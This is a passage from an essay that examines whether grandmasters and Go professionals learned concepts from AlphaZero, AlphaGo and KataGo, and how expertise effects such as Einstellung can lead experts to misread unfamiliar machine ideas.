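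White seems to have lost time, but the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, and after an exchange of knights White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White captures the knight instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures.

White has given up the queen (9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points). AlphaZero still rates White as better because Black's king is vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* compares the two positions and reaches the same conclusion.

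In another puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster missed this too, but explained several purposes of the move after seeing the solution. The queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4 and prepares a later pawn push to b4. That push sacrifices a pawn and opens lines near White's own king, and the grandmaster called it "not natural".

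On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four after it. Schut and colleagues treat this as evidence that humans can learn the concept. But if the chance of solving each puzzle stayed at 36%, as assumed above, about one of 13 concepts would show a jump from zero to two or more by luck. The researchers also picked this example after seeing the results.

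It is also unclear what the grandmaster would have learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or defensive purposes, often while improving one's own pieces. They concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be immediately clear. They also compared the concept's vector with those of known chess concepts and found that it was related to space and to recapturing pieces, but this doesn't establish what the grandmaster would have learned.

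According to the Lichess post, lack of a concept probably doesn't explain why the grandmasters missed the bishop move. Strong players already know the idea of provoking a pawn weakness. A player might consider moving the bishop to g5 but reject it because they don't see the queen sacrifice several moves later, or might see both ideas and misjudge which matters more. In that case, the mistake comes from weaker calculation.

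This objection explains the low scores before the lesson better than the improvement after it, since an hour of study is unlikely to improve a world-class player's calculation much. But the lesson could have changed which moves the grandmasters calculated. A player who has just seen AlphaZero sacrifice a queen for long-term pressure may examine the next such sacrifice for longer before dismissing it.

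### Space before material

Another concept involves valuing space above material, and the lesson on it seems to have failed. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's pawn push to g4 before the lesson but rejected its pawn push to a4 afterwards.

If the grandmaster had learned a general rule about space and material, a4 should have looked more attractive. The two puzzles may share a pattern in AlphaZero's network that a human can't easily see. Or the grandmaster may have understood the rule but judged a4 an exception, or the second puzzle may have been harder. A single pair of puzzles isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

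The lesson also showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's successful lines but no similar positions where the same idea was wrong, so it did little to help them judge when a sacrifice for space would fail.

### Did the grandmasters learn concepts or habits?

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group for the grandmasters. The control group for the AI students showed that the choice of training positions mattered. An equivalent group of grandmasters would have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions for an hour before taking the final test.

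Without such a group, general priming could explain the improvement. After the second phase, the grandmasters knew that the answers were often quiet moves, strange moves or sacrifices. A player who looked harder at such moves would score higher on any set of AlphaZero puzzles, even without learning any of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and reply that top players are arguably less susceptible to priming than weaker players, because they routinely look for ideas that are not obvious. That is plausible, but one of the grandmasters matched none of AlphaZero's moves in the first 12 puzzles, so that player had plenty of room to improve through a general change of approach.

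The grandmasters could also have learned how the test worked. A grandmaster who noticed during the second phase that AlphaZero treats all drawing moves alike could answer later puzzles by that standard without having learned any new chess.

The study could have included a control without more grandmasters. Each grandmaster received a different set of concepts, so the researchers could have added a few puzzles from another participant's set to both tests. Similar improvement on the taught and untaught concepts would have suggested priming or practice, while greater improvement on the taught ones would have been good evidence of specific learning. Schut and colleagues chose instead to use the grandmasters' limited time to cover more concepts, because they could not know in advance which ones people could learn.

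Uneven difficulty is a less serious problem. The random split between phases made harder puzzles as likely to fall after the lesson as before it. The differences in difficulty add noise, which the standard error already reflects, but do not bias the result towards improvement. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking. A grandmaster who expects a brilliant idea may reject a simple correct move, which would make the lesson look less effective than it was.

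Lomasov and colleagues point out that the puzzles came only from standard chess, so the test could not show whether the grandmasters would recognise the concepts in very different positions.

The individual answers are private, so outsiders cannot check how the 13 changes were distributed or how the researchers judged the grandmasters' reasoning. But all the puzzles are public, so other researchers could give them to strong players and include the missing control.

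### AlphaZero as the answer key

The experiment measures transfer from AlphaZero to the grandmasters, and a better control would show more clearly what they learned. Even then, the experiment would not test whether the grandmasters could tell a good concept from a bad one, because an answer counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero.

Suppose AlphaZero consistently chooses a bad plan in a certain type of position. The extraction method would find a vector for the plan just as it does for a good one, because it only requires AlphaZero to choose one line over another. The AI student could learn to copy the mistake, so the plan could pass the teachability filter. It might even look especially novel because good human players avoid it.

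The researchers checked their puzzles by letting AlphaZero play against itself from each position. This would catch a plan that AlphaZero can refute once the consequences appear on the board, but not a mistake it makes whether it plays White or Black.

A grandmaster who learned the bad plan would then score higher on the final test than one who recognized that it was bad. In this experiment, a false endorsement of an unsound concept would therefore have counted as successful learning of a sound one.

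AlphaZero's preferred move is not always the best one. Zahavy and colleagues studied chess puzzles that humans can solve but computers find difficult, often because the puzzles require long-term planning or contain positions unlike those the computer trained on. They trained a group of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. The group solved more of these puzzles than the ordinary AlphaZero, and it gained 50 Elo points by using different players for different openings.

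In ordinary positions, AlphaZero's moves are usually very good, and there is no particular reason to think the 13 concepts were unsound. But when nearly all the concepts are good, even an expert who accepts every one will seem reliable.

The researchers also did not restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move, so in some puzzles, such as the drawn rook endgame, a grandmaster could lose points for choosing a sound alternative. A grandmaster who suspected that AlphaZero was wrong got no credit for saying so, and the safest approach was to guess AlphaZero's move.

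The grandmasters' comments have the same limitation. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they knew the lines came from a program stronger than they were. The study doesn't show how often they would have praised a flawed line presented in the same way. To find out, the researchers would have had to include unsound plans and sham concepts, and let the grandmasters reject them.

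## Have players as a whole learned from stronger machines?

Four grandmasters can't show what happens when a whole profession studies with stronger machines for years. The best evidence comes from Go, where machines overtook people suddenly. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more territory at the end wins. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In October 2017, programmers released Leela Zero, a free program that anyone could study with.

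Professionals' moves changed afterwards, which could mean either that they were imitating the machine or that they had absorbed its concepts. Imitators can only repeat the machine's moves in situations where its move is already known, so players who had absorbed its concepts would also play better in positions that neither the machine's games nor opening preparation had covered.

### The ideas that spread

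One of AlphaGo's ideas was to invade a corner early at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. Players had long thought this a poor opening move because the textbook sequence secured the corner but gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. DeepMind explains that AlphaGo left out some of the exchanges in that sequence, so the corner was slightly less secure but the opponent gained less. At least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game.

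Other corner sequences spread too. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard human sequences during training and then dropped some in favour of its own. He says professionals studied the new sequences and made them the norm in top-level play.

The overall change in openings was smaller than these examples suggest. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Players experimented far more in the 1930s.

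Adoption is weak evidence of understanding, because players also follow authority. Beheim describes an opening move that was popular and had a respectable record when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996. It soon vanished from professional play. Players could drop a move in the same way because a machine rated it poorly.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that humans have chosen the same moves as a strong program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying it. But players who understood the game better would also agree with a strong program more often.

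### How much better did the moves become?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human. They defined the quality of a move as

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

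If KataGo's choice would give a 54% chance of winning and the player's choice gives 51%, the move scores 97. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found learning mainly in that phase.

They also measured how soon each game diverged from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted the number of the first move that produced a new sequence from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 scored 50 for novelty.

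Move quality had barely changed in 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. The first new move also began to come earlier in games. The table uses the study's estimates to compare the quality of each game's first new move with its other moves. Each figure is the difference in win rate, in percentage points, from the other moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
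|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

New moves improved more than other moves, but mostly by catching up from clearly worse to almost as good. Each game also has only one new move, or about one in 60 of the moves studied, so their extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average. New moves might have helped indirectly, for example by leading to positions that players handled better. But the title's claim that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty goes beyond the evidence, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal question to future research.

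Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of win rate against an opponent who hasn't improved. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale, provides a way to convert this into territory. White receives bonus points for moving second. On the blogger's computer, raising this bonus by one point increased White's win rate on an empty board from 44% to 60%. By this rough conversion, the whole improvement in the opening is worth about one point of territory. The median final lead in recent professional games was about 12 points, according to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026).

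Choi and colleagues found a larger effect, according to *Computers and chess masters*. They measured an improvement of over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release, which levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. These younger players may have learned more deeply or memorised more, and the averages fit either explanation.

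### Did access to the machine cause the improvement?

In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used the Go program Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. On average, a player's move had an estimated win rate 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's choice.

Go players hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's match, although DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. They clearly improved once Leela Zero was available. The researchers conclude that people learn when they can see a machine's reasoning, and that seeing its moves is not enough.

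This conclusion is plausible, but the new tools did not explain the program's moves in words. They showed its candidate moves, its estimated win rates, its predicted continuation, and its reply to any move the player tried. This could help a player understand the program, but it also made memorising much easier. Players had only a limited set of published AlphaGo games to study, whereas with Leela Zero they could look up the program's move in any position.

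Military service provides better evidence that access to AI mattered. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and Go professionals in the army had little opportunity to study with AI. After Leela Zero's release, players outside the army reduced their average loss per move by 0.28 points more than those serving. The researchers found no significant effect of military service before AlphaGo, so service itself probably does not explain the difference.

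The soldiers missed the chance both to memorise the machine's moves and to understand them. They also had less contact with colleagues who were studying with AI. The comparison is therefore good evidence that access to AI improved play, directly or through other players, but it doesn't show what kind of learning took place.

### New boards made of familiar corners

In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the machine's choices, and found four results that seemed to count against this:

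- Quality still rose when they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice.
- Quality rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.
- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred move.
- Games still became new earlier after the researchers added 600,000 moves from machine games to the database, dated just before superhuman AI appeared.

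tuesdaybornwhale objects that Go players don't memorise whole boards. They memorise joseki, which are standard sequences for one corner or side, and these areas hardly affect each other early in the game. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the whole board was new from move 7, but at move 36 neither player had yet made a move that they hadn't memorised for that part of the board.

If a player knows ten sequences for each of the four corners, those sequences can combine in 10,000 ways, before counting the different orders in which players might switch between corners. Nearly every game could then be new as a whole even if each part came from memory. The 600,000 machine moves would make only about 10,000 games of 60 moves, so they could not cover all the combinations.

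The objection also weakens the other tests. Early in a game, the machine often rates ten or more moves almost equally, and strong players know many of them. A player who chooses the machine's fourth-ranked move may have memorised it too. An opponent who doesn't play the top-ranked move has often just picked another familiar one.

The tests make it unlikely that players reproduced whole games from memory, but they can't rule out that players memorised small patterns and combined them. Combining them well takes skill, because a player has to choose corner sequences that suit the rest of the board. Shin and colleagues did not measure this skill separately.

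### What happened after the opening?

If players had absorbed general concepts, the improvement should be clearest in the middle of the game, where positions are too varied to memorise. But in the Korean data, Shin and colleagues found improvement in moves 1 to 50 and none in moves 51 to 140. tuesdaybornwhale concludes that professionals copied patterns without understanding them well enough to play better in the middle of the game, where most games are decided.

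This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers' detailed analysis, which accounts for differences between players, covers only the first 50 moves. For later moves, they compared only average curves. The data also end less than two and a half years after Leela Zero's release, and harder concepts may take longer to learn.

Win rates may also hide progress. A mistake that loses one point of territory lowers a player's win rate a lot in an even game but hardly at all when one side is far ahead. If better openings now keep games closer until move 51, the same mistake will lower the win rate more than it used to. Players could then make fewer or smaller mistakes in the middle of the game without improving their scores.

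Go players may also be playing harder positions. Cerioli and colleagues studied professional games from 1980 to 2026, using a measure they call strategic tension. They treat a position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. To find the links between these parts, they add a stone at random and see how KataGo's forecast of who will control each part changes. Two parts are strongly linked if their forecasts tend to change together, especially if the parts are close together. Tension is high when many parts are strongly linked, so that a player can't settle one without affecting others.

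Tension was fairly stable until it began to rise around 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its old level. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match, so AlphaGo cannot have started it, though it may have accelerated it. Beginners' games have even more tension than professionals' games, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' stones get tangled in local fights, while modern professionals' games resemble those of strong programs in how far apart successive moves are and how many stones players capture.

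Cerioli and colleagues also counted how often professionals since 2016 made moves that lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate. While the game was still undecided, they made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. Between moves 80 and 150, the error rate was about 5 to 10%. This fits the idea that players know their openings well and struggle more once positions become complicated.

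The paper's title says that AI teaches humans to handle complexity, but the results show only that professionals now play more complex positions. To show that professionals also handle these positions better, the researchers would need the same error counts for games before 2016, in positions of similar difficulty. This measure would also avoid the problem with win rates, because it counts points of territory.

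### Chess and shogi

The evidence on AlphaZero's influence in tournament chess is more anecdotal. The Decoder reports that Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player. That suggests it influenced one of the best players in history, but it doesn't show which concepts he learned or whether he could have learned them from other engines.

A comparison of games before and after AlphaZero would be harder to interpret in chess than in Go, because chess professionals had already been studying with stronger engines for years. But chess offers a better test in one respect. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new move is more likely to leave them without a remembered answer. Researchers could study the play that follows new moves in tournament games and check whether players have become better at, for example,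 judging when to use a move to provoke a pawn weakness, one of the ideas in the grandmaster experiment.

Game results are weaker evidence of learning than the quality of moves. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* studied professionals in shogi, or Japanese chess, and found that AI had narrowed the performance gap between players of the same age. But if all professionals improve equally, their win rates against each other stay the same. A narrower gap could also mean that weaker players had caught up by memorising the same openings.

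### Using the machine as a teacher

In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the next two. In an interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that another strong program, FineArt, usually wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who get the same head start.

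Shin's wins seem to include both kinds of learning. In the second game, he followed a long, complicated corner sequence that he had memorised from KataGo. In the third, he gave up small parts of his lead to simplify the position and won by 11.5 points. That required good judgement in a new position, but it doesn't show that he learned this judgement from a machine. Morse notes that the organisers had not set KataGo to play as aggressively as it can in handicap games.

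According to Morse, Shin has sometimes pointed out moves he believes KataGo gets wrong. If deeper analysis confirmed his corrections, they would be better evidence of understanding than his agreement with KataGo, because he could not have copied them from its recommendations.

Morse thinks the machines' main lesson about openings is that a player can break off any standard sequence early when the position elsewhere on the board justifies it. He says top players now rely more on principles than on exact sequences. This is one teacher's impression, and it conflicts with tuesdaybornwhale's, but a player could not apply the concept Morse describes just by memorising.

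They agree more about how people should study. Morse recommends forming a theory about a position, testing it on KataGo and then working out why it failed. He warns that players who look at the answer first may never form a question. tuesdaybornwhale describes a constant temptation to stop thinking while the program is running. None of the Go population studies recorded how players used their programs, so a flat average in the later moves could combine players who learned a lot with others who mostly looked up answers. A study could separate them by recording whether players chose a move before looking at the machine's.

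The early corner invasion would be a good test of whether professionals absorbed a concept. Researchers could collect positions whose arrangement around the corner appears in no earlier human game or large collection of machine games. The machine's usual sequence would be right in half of these positions, and the rest of the board would make it a mistake in the other half. Researchers could then compare professionals' choices before 2016 and after 2017 in positions of similar difficulty. If players only imitate the machine, they should now do better where the usual sequence works and no better, or even worse, where it fails. If they have absorbed the concept, they should do better in both halves.

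## Why do experts misread unfamiliar ideas?

A Go player who reduces the machine's early corner invasion to "take the corner whenever you can" has misread it, because the machine's choice also depends on the rest of the board. Experts know the most ideas that they could mistake for a machine's concept, and they rely on recognition to work quickly. Recognition can mislead them by bringing an idea to mind so fast that they never find a better one, or by adding details that aren't there.

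### A familiar checkmate

In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution that comes to mind first keeps a person from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After practising one method on five puzzles, more than 80% of participants kept using it on puzzles that had a shorter solution, and 64% failed a later puzzle that only the shorter method could solve. In a control group without the practice, 5% failed that puzzle.

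Luchins's participants had learned their method minutes earlier, whereas *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested chess players with years of experience. The players saw a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. The familiar way, a smothered mate that every strong player knows, takes five moves. White sacrifices the queen so that a black rook has to capture it next to the black king, and a knight then gives mate because the king has no free square. In the less familiar way, which takes three moves, the queen gives check on e6, moves to h6 and then mates on h7 or g7.

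In a control position, one black bishop stood on h5 instead of c6. From h5 it guarded a square the knight needed, so the smothered mate failed but the three-move mate still worked.

The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win and to think aloud, with no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then tried the control position. Weaker players tried only the control position.

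| Players (average Elo) | Found the short mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters (2554) | 100% | not tested |
| 6 International Masters (2443) | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters (2305) | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters (2129) | 0% | 100% |
| 8 club players (1895) | not tested | 63% |
| 8 club players (1677) | not tested | 13% |
| 8 club players (1506) | not tested | 0% |

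When the smothered mate was available, experts below grandmaster level performed about as well as players rated roughly 600 points lower did when it wasn't. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the available points.

The groups were small, so 600 points is a rough figure. It also depends on how long the players kept looking. All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, but those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. In the control position, candidate masters needed two minutes on average. The club players in the control position had no ready answer to settle for.

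Bilalić and colleagues point out that the successful players searched no longer than the others, so persistence doesn't explain why stronger players did better. But persistence probably explains part of the overall effect. A candidate master who needs two minutes to find a mate is unlikely to find it in eight seconds, and a player who already has an answer that works has no reason to keep searching.

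Experts also underestimated the effect, since an idea looks easy to find once someone has pointed it out. Twelve of them saw both solutions and guessed that 86% of International Masters, 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. The actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

### Where the players were looking

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) recorded players' eye movements to find out why they missed the shorter mate. Separate groups of candidate masters each tried one of the two positions. As before, nobody found the three-move mate when the smothered mate was possible, and everyone found it in the control position.

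Some squares matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the shorter mate, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet could compare how long players looked at each set. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) reports that players who said they were looking for a shorter solution kept looking at the squares for the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares for the shorter mate. In the control position, players at first divided their attention about equally, then focused on the right squares shortly before they announced the solution.

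The researchers conclude that once players recognise a pattern, their attention goes to whatever fits it, without their noticing. If so, an expert may sincerely report having considered other explanations of a machine's move when they hardly did.

The effect can also persist after the familiar solution stops working. Players who started with the control position solved it in 37 seconds on average. Those who had first seen the version with the smothered mate took 78 seconds, even though they already knew most of the position.

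### When the familiar move is a mistake

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether the effect depends on the quality of the familiar move. They gave four positions to 17 experts with an average rating of 2223 and 17 unrated club players. Each position seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it. The best move was elsewhere on the board.

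In one position, the familiar move was a bishop check that was good but not best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. In the other three positions, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most of the club players avoided it too.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback. A player who calculates it sees the opponent's refutation and has a reason to look for another move, while a fairly good move gives no such warning. But this feedback only helps players who see the refutation. In an earlier study by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move lost by force, yet only 13% of the candidate masters found the best move.

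Looking at the familiar area of the board, in this case the corner, does not always mean a player is stuck. Experts who chose the bishop check kept looking at the corner throughout, while those who found the best move gradually looked away. But the successful experts also often glanced back at it, and some were working out how the best move would help their pieces there.

Two of the eight experts who chose the check had not ruled out checkmate, although the position contained none. These two came closest to fully misreading the position, because they missed a better move and also mistook an unfamiliar position for a familiar one.

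### Are the strongest players safe?

All six grandmasters found the three-move mate. Stronger players also did better in a second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, which used five positions with more ordinary tactics. Players had five minutes to find the best move. All the experts solved the easiest position. On the other four, International Masters and grandmasters succeeded 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

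Part of this advantage came from seeing the best move immediately, which the top group did half the time and candidate masters 9% of the time. But stronger players were also better at getting past the familiar idea. In three of these four positions, top players didn't see the best move at once on 12 occasions, but still found it on 11 of them. Candidate masters managed this on 11 of 32 occasions.

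A third experiment showed that a familiar objection can also block a good idea. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three positions in turn. In the first, Black's best plan was to push a pawn to g5. In the second, a white bishop stood on e2, which made the push bad. All the players knew this and solved both positions.

In the third position, the bishop was still on e2, but a white knight was on b3 instead of d4. The knight could not reach f3 in time to challenge Black, so the push worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found the push, and all seven weaker players failed. Most players considered it and dismissed it, much as grandmasters in the AlphaZero study sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. The order of the positions probably made the task harder, because the players had just rejected the same push for a good reason.

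Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise. This fits their results, but it may not hold for alien concepts. They explain the grandmasters' success mainly by a better store of chess patterns, which includes rarer solutions and enough cues to recall them within seconds. No human has a stored pattern for an alien concept. The third experiment is more encouraging. When the alternatives looked unsatisfactory, the grandmasters went back to a plan they had dismissed, and an expert could do the same with an unfamiliar idea.

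All these experiments asked players to find a move. An expert validating a machine concept already knows the move and has to find the reason for it. No study has tested whether the Einstellung effect works the same way in that task, but it plausibly does. An expert who decides that AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 is defensive has an explanation that fits the move, and may then study the squares around White's king and overlook the regrouping on the other side of the board.

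### Remembering what was not there

If an expert doesn't check the default value in a template's slot, the value can become part of what the expert remembers. Template theory therefore predicts that people who know more about a subject will sometimes remember typical details they never saw.

*The Dark Side of Expertise* (Castel, McCabe and colleagues, 2007) reports such errors among American football fans. Forty undergraduates studied 11 animal names that were also professional team names, such as broncos, falcons and bears. The list left out three other animal teams: eagles, panthers and cardinals. Ten minutes later, the students who knew more about football recalled more of the names on the list but also wrongly recalled more of the three missing ones. Students who knew more about football and those who knew less did equally well on a list of body parts, so the difference wasn't simply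 due to better or worse memory overall.

These experts were just students who scored in the top half on a football quiz. The researchers didn't ask how sure the students were of their memories, so the study is evidence that knowledge can produce false memories, but not that experts are confident in them.

Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025), in *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, question whether such errors reflect worse memory. They showed team logos to football and ice hockey fans and later asked which ones they had seen. Fans wrongly recognised more logos from their own sport, but they remembered those logos as well as the others. They were just more willing to say they had seen a logo, because they could not tell whether it felt familiar from the experiment or from years of watching the sport. When shown new photographs of games, fans remembered those from their own sport better.

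This suggests that experts go wrong when they treat general familiarity as evidence about the specific case. They could make the same mistake when judging the machine's idea, because even if the idea is new, its parts often aren't.

In the closest evidence from chess, stronger players seem to have remembered what they expected to happen next. Lichess' *Science of Chess* describes a 2006 study by Ferrari, Didierjean and Marmèche, who compared players rated about 1900 with players rated about 1500. The players saw a series of positions for five seconds each and later had to tell them apart from new ones. Some of the new positions were one move later than a position from the series, and others were one move earlier. The stronger players falsely recognised the later positions more often than the earlier ones, while the weaker players made both errors equally often.

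This supports the idea that stored patterns can add expected information, but it doesn't show that the information came from a template's slots. In Gobet and Simon's mirror experiment, however, players mostly left pieces out and did not put many more on wrong squares, although default values should have led them to put pieces where they usually stand. Default values are still a plausible cause of misreading, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the Einstellung effect.

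### A bishop that moves sideways

Knowledge can also interfere with imagining something unusual. *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, by Waters and Gobet, describes a 1992 experiment by Bachmann and Oit. People closed their eyes, listened to a series of directions (up, down, left or right) and imagined a spot or a chess piece moving accordingly. They then said where it ended up.

Chess players were no better than non-players at following a spot on a plain grid. They did better with a chess piece on a chessboard, but skilled players found it hard to imagine the piece moving in a way that chess doesn't allow, such as a bishop moving sideways instead of diagonally. This interference resembles the Stroop effect, in which people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue.

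Waters and Gobet found a possible sign of the same interference in a memory experiment with 36 players. They showed the players positions in which every piece stood on the corner where four squares meet. According to CHREST, players have to mentally shift each piece diagonally back to the middle of its square before they can recognise a chunk. Players remembered these positions much less well than normal ones. They also remembered bishops better than knights, possibly because bishops move diagonally and knights don't.

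These results concern movements that break the rules of chess, while AlphaZero's moves are always legal, and a single move such as a queen retreat is easy to picture. The interference may matter more when a machine uses a piece in an unusual role for several moves, because the expert has to imagine each step while the piece's usual role keeps coming to mind. This is an extrapolation from the results. An expert who can move real pieces on a board would avoid most of the problem.

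### Move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn early that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Silver recalls that players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

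The Einstellung effect could explain why players did not expect the move. They think first of a shoulder hit on the usual lines, and the rule against playing on the fifth line is a ready-made objection, like the bishop on e2 in the opening experiment.

Default values are consistent with the players' suspicion about the operator. If a player's pattern for a shoulder hit includes the third or fourth line, a stone on another line conflicts with it, and the player may doubt that the stone was placed correctly. People do something similar with odd playing cards. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1949 experiment by Bruner and Postman in which people briefly saw cards such as a black three of hearts. Even after looking for a full second, they often reported the usual colour for the suit. The Go players had far longer to look, so they noticed the odd placement and questioned how it had come about.

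Suspecting an error is fairly safe, because someone can check with the operator. A lasting misreading was more likely afterwards, when people tried to explain the move. Marc Lanctot, who was watching at DeepMind's London office, says he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two discussing and rationalising what AlphaGo's plan might be. AlphaGo won the game, which supported every explanation that made the move look good. These recollections don't record which explanations people proposed, so move 37 only illustrates how misreading could happen.

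### New ideas under old names

Experts can also misread an idea by putting it in an existing category. Weak poker players sometimes bet far more than the pot for no good reason, so top players associated such bets with bad play and largely ignored them. In 2017 the program Libratus used them to beat leading professionals, sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Unlike a beginner, Libratus chose when to make these bets and balanced strong hands with bluffs.

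Something similar happened in Diplomacy, a board game about war and alliances in Europe. Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany, usually a land power, mainly with fleets, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says most opponents playing France didn't attack because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. They had judged this Germany by its usual category, and the program's strategy depended on France not attacking.

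Chess players could make this mistake with "space". A side has more space when its pawns are further forward and its pieces have more room behind them. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concept of provoking a weakness was related to space, among other things. If someone therefore labelled the concept "space", players would think of familiar plans, such as advancing pawns and avoiding exchanges. A player might then check whether White gains room and treat the queen sacrifice as a separate tactical detail, although the sacrifice works because the black king is weakened.

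The grandmasters saw no labels, so the researchers didn't lead them into this error. But they could have supplied a label themselves, and a short test might not have revealed it. Suppose the machine's concept and ordinary "space" lead to the same move in 90% of positions. A player who has learned only "space" would then have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of choosing the machine's move in all four puzzles of a test. The test would need 29 randomly chosen puzzles to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the two ideas lead to different moves. A tester who can guess which familiar idea the player has substituted could choose such positions deliberately and use far fewer puzzles.

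### What experts gain from knowing more

Familiar ideas also make new ones easier to learn. In CHREST, adding to an existing chunk takes a quarter of the time needed to create a new one. Erik Wing and colleagues found that the structure of expert birdwatchers' knowledge helped them remember new information by reducing interference (Neuroscience News, *Study Examines Memory in Birdwatchers, Finds Having Expert Knowledge Helps Us Memorize*). An expert who begins by calling a machine concept "space" can therefore connect it to existing knowledge and correct the details later, but the old name does harm if the expert never corrects them.

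A study of bridge players suggests that experts can keep an overall advantage even when their knowledge hinders them. In 1989 Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules and had experts and novices play against a computer. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted the experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. But nobody is yet an expert in alien concepts either, so the study may be a better guide to them than most chess experiments.

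Experts can also learn from machines where their habits have limited their search. Poker professionals now make very large bets more often, and Silver says that a shoulder hit on the fifth line has become part of Go knowledge. In both games, experts revised a rule after a machine broke it successfully in public, whatever their first reaction had been.

The control position in the chess experiments suggests a way to help experts notice a machine's idea. Every player who had missed the three-move mate found it once the smothered mate was impossible. Teachers could begin with positions where the machine's idea works but the most familiar alternative clearly fails, then show positions where both seem to work. Starting with the ambiguous positions could slow learning, since the players who had already seen the smothered mate took about twice as long.

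## When do experts endorse a concept that is unsound or absent?

In the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov may have credited the machine with an idea it did not have. Kasparov was winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on move 44. Its operators resigned a move later, according to the game record in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built Deep Blue, said in an interview broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014) that at the end of this game the computer had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a different one at the last second. Campbell had already told the writer Nate Silver that a bug caused the switch. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, the bug kept the computer from choosing any of the moves it had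 analysed, so it played one at random.

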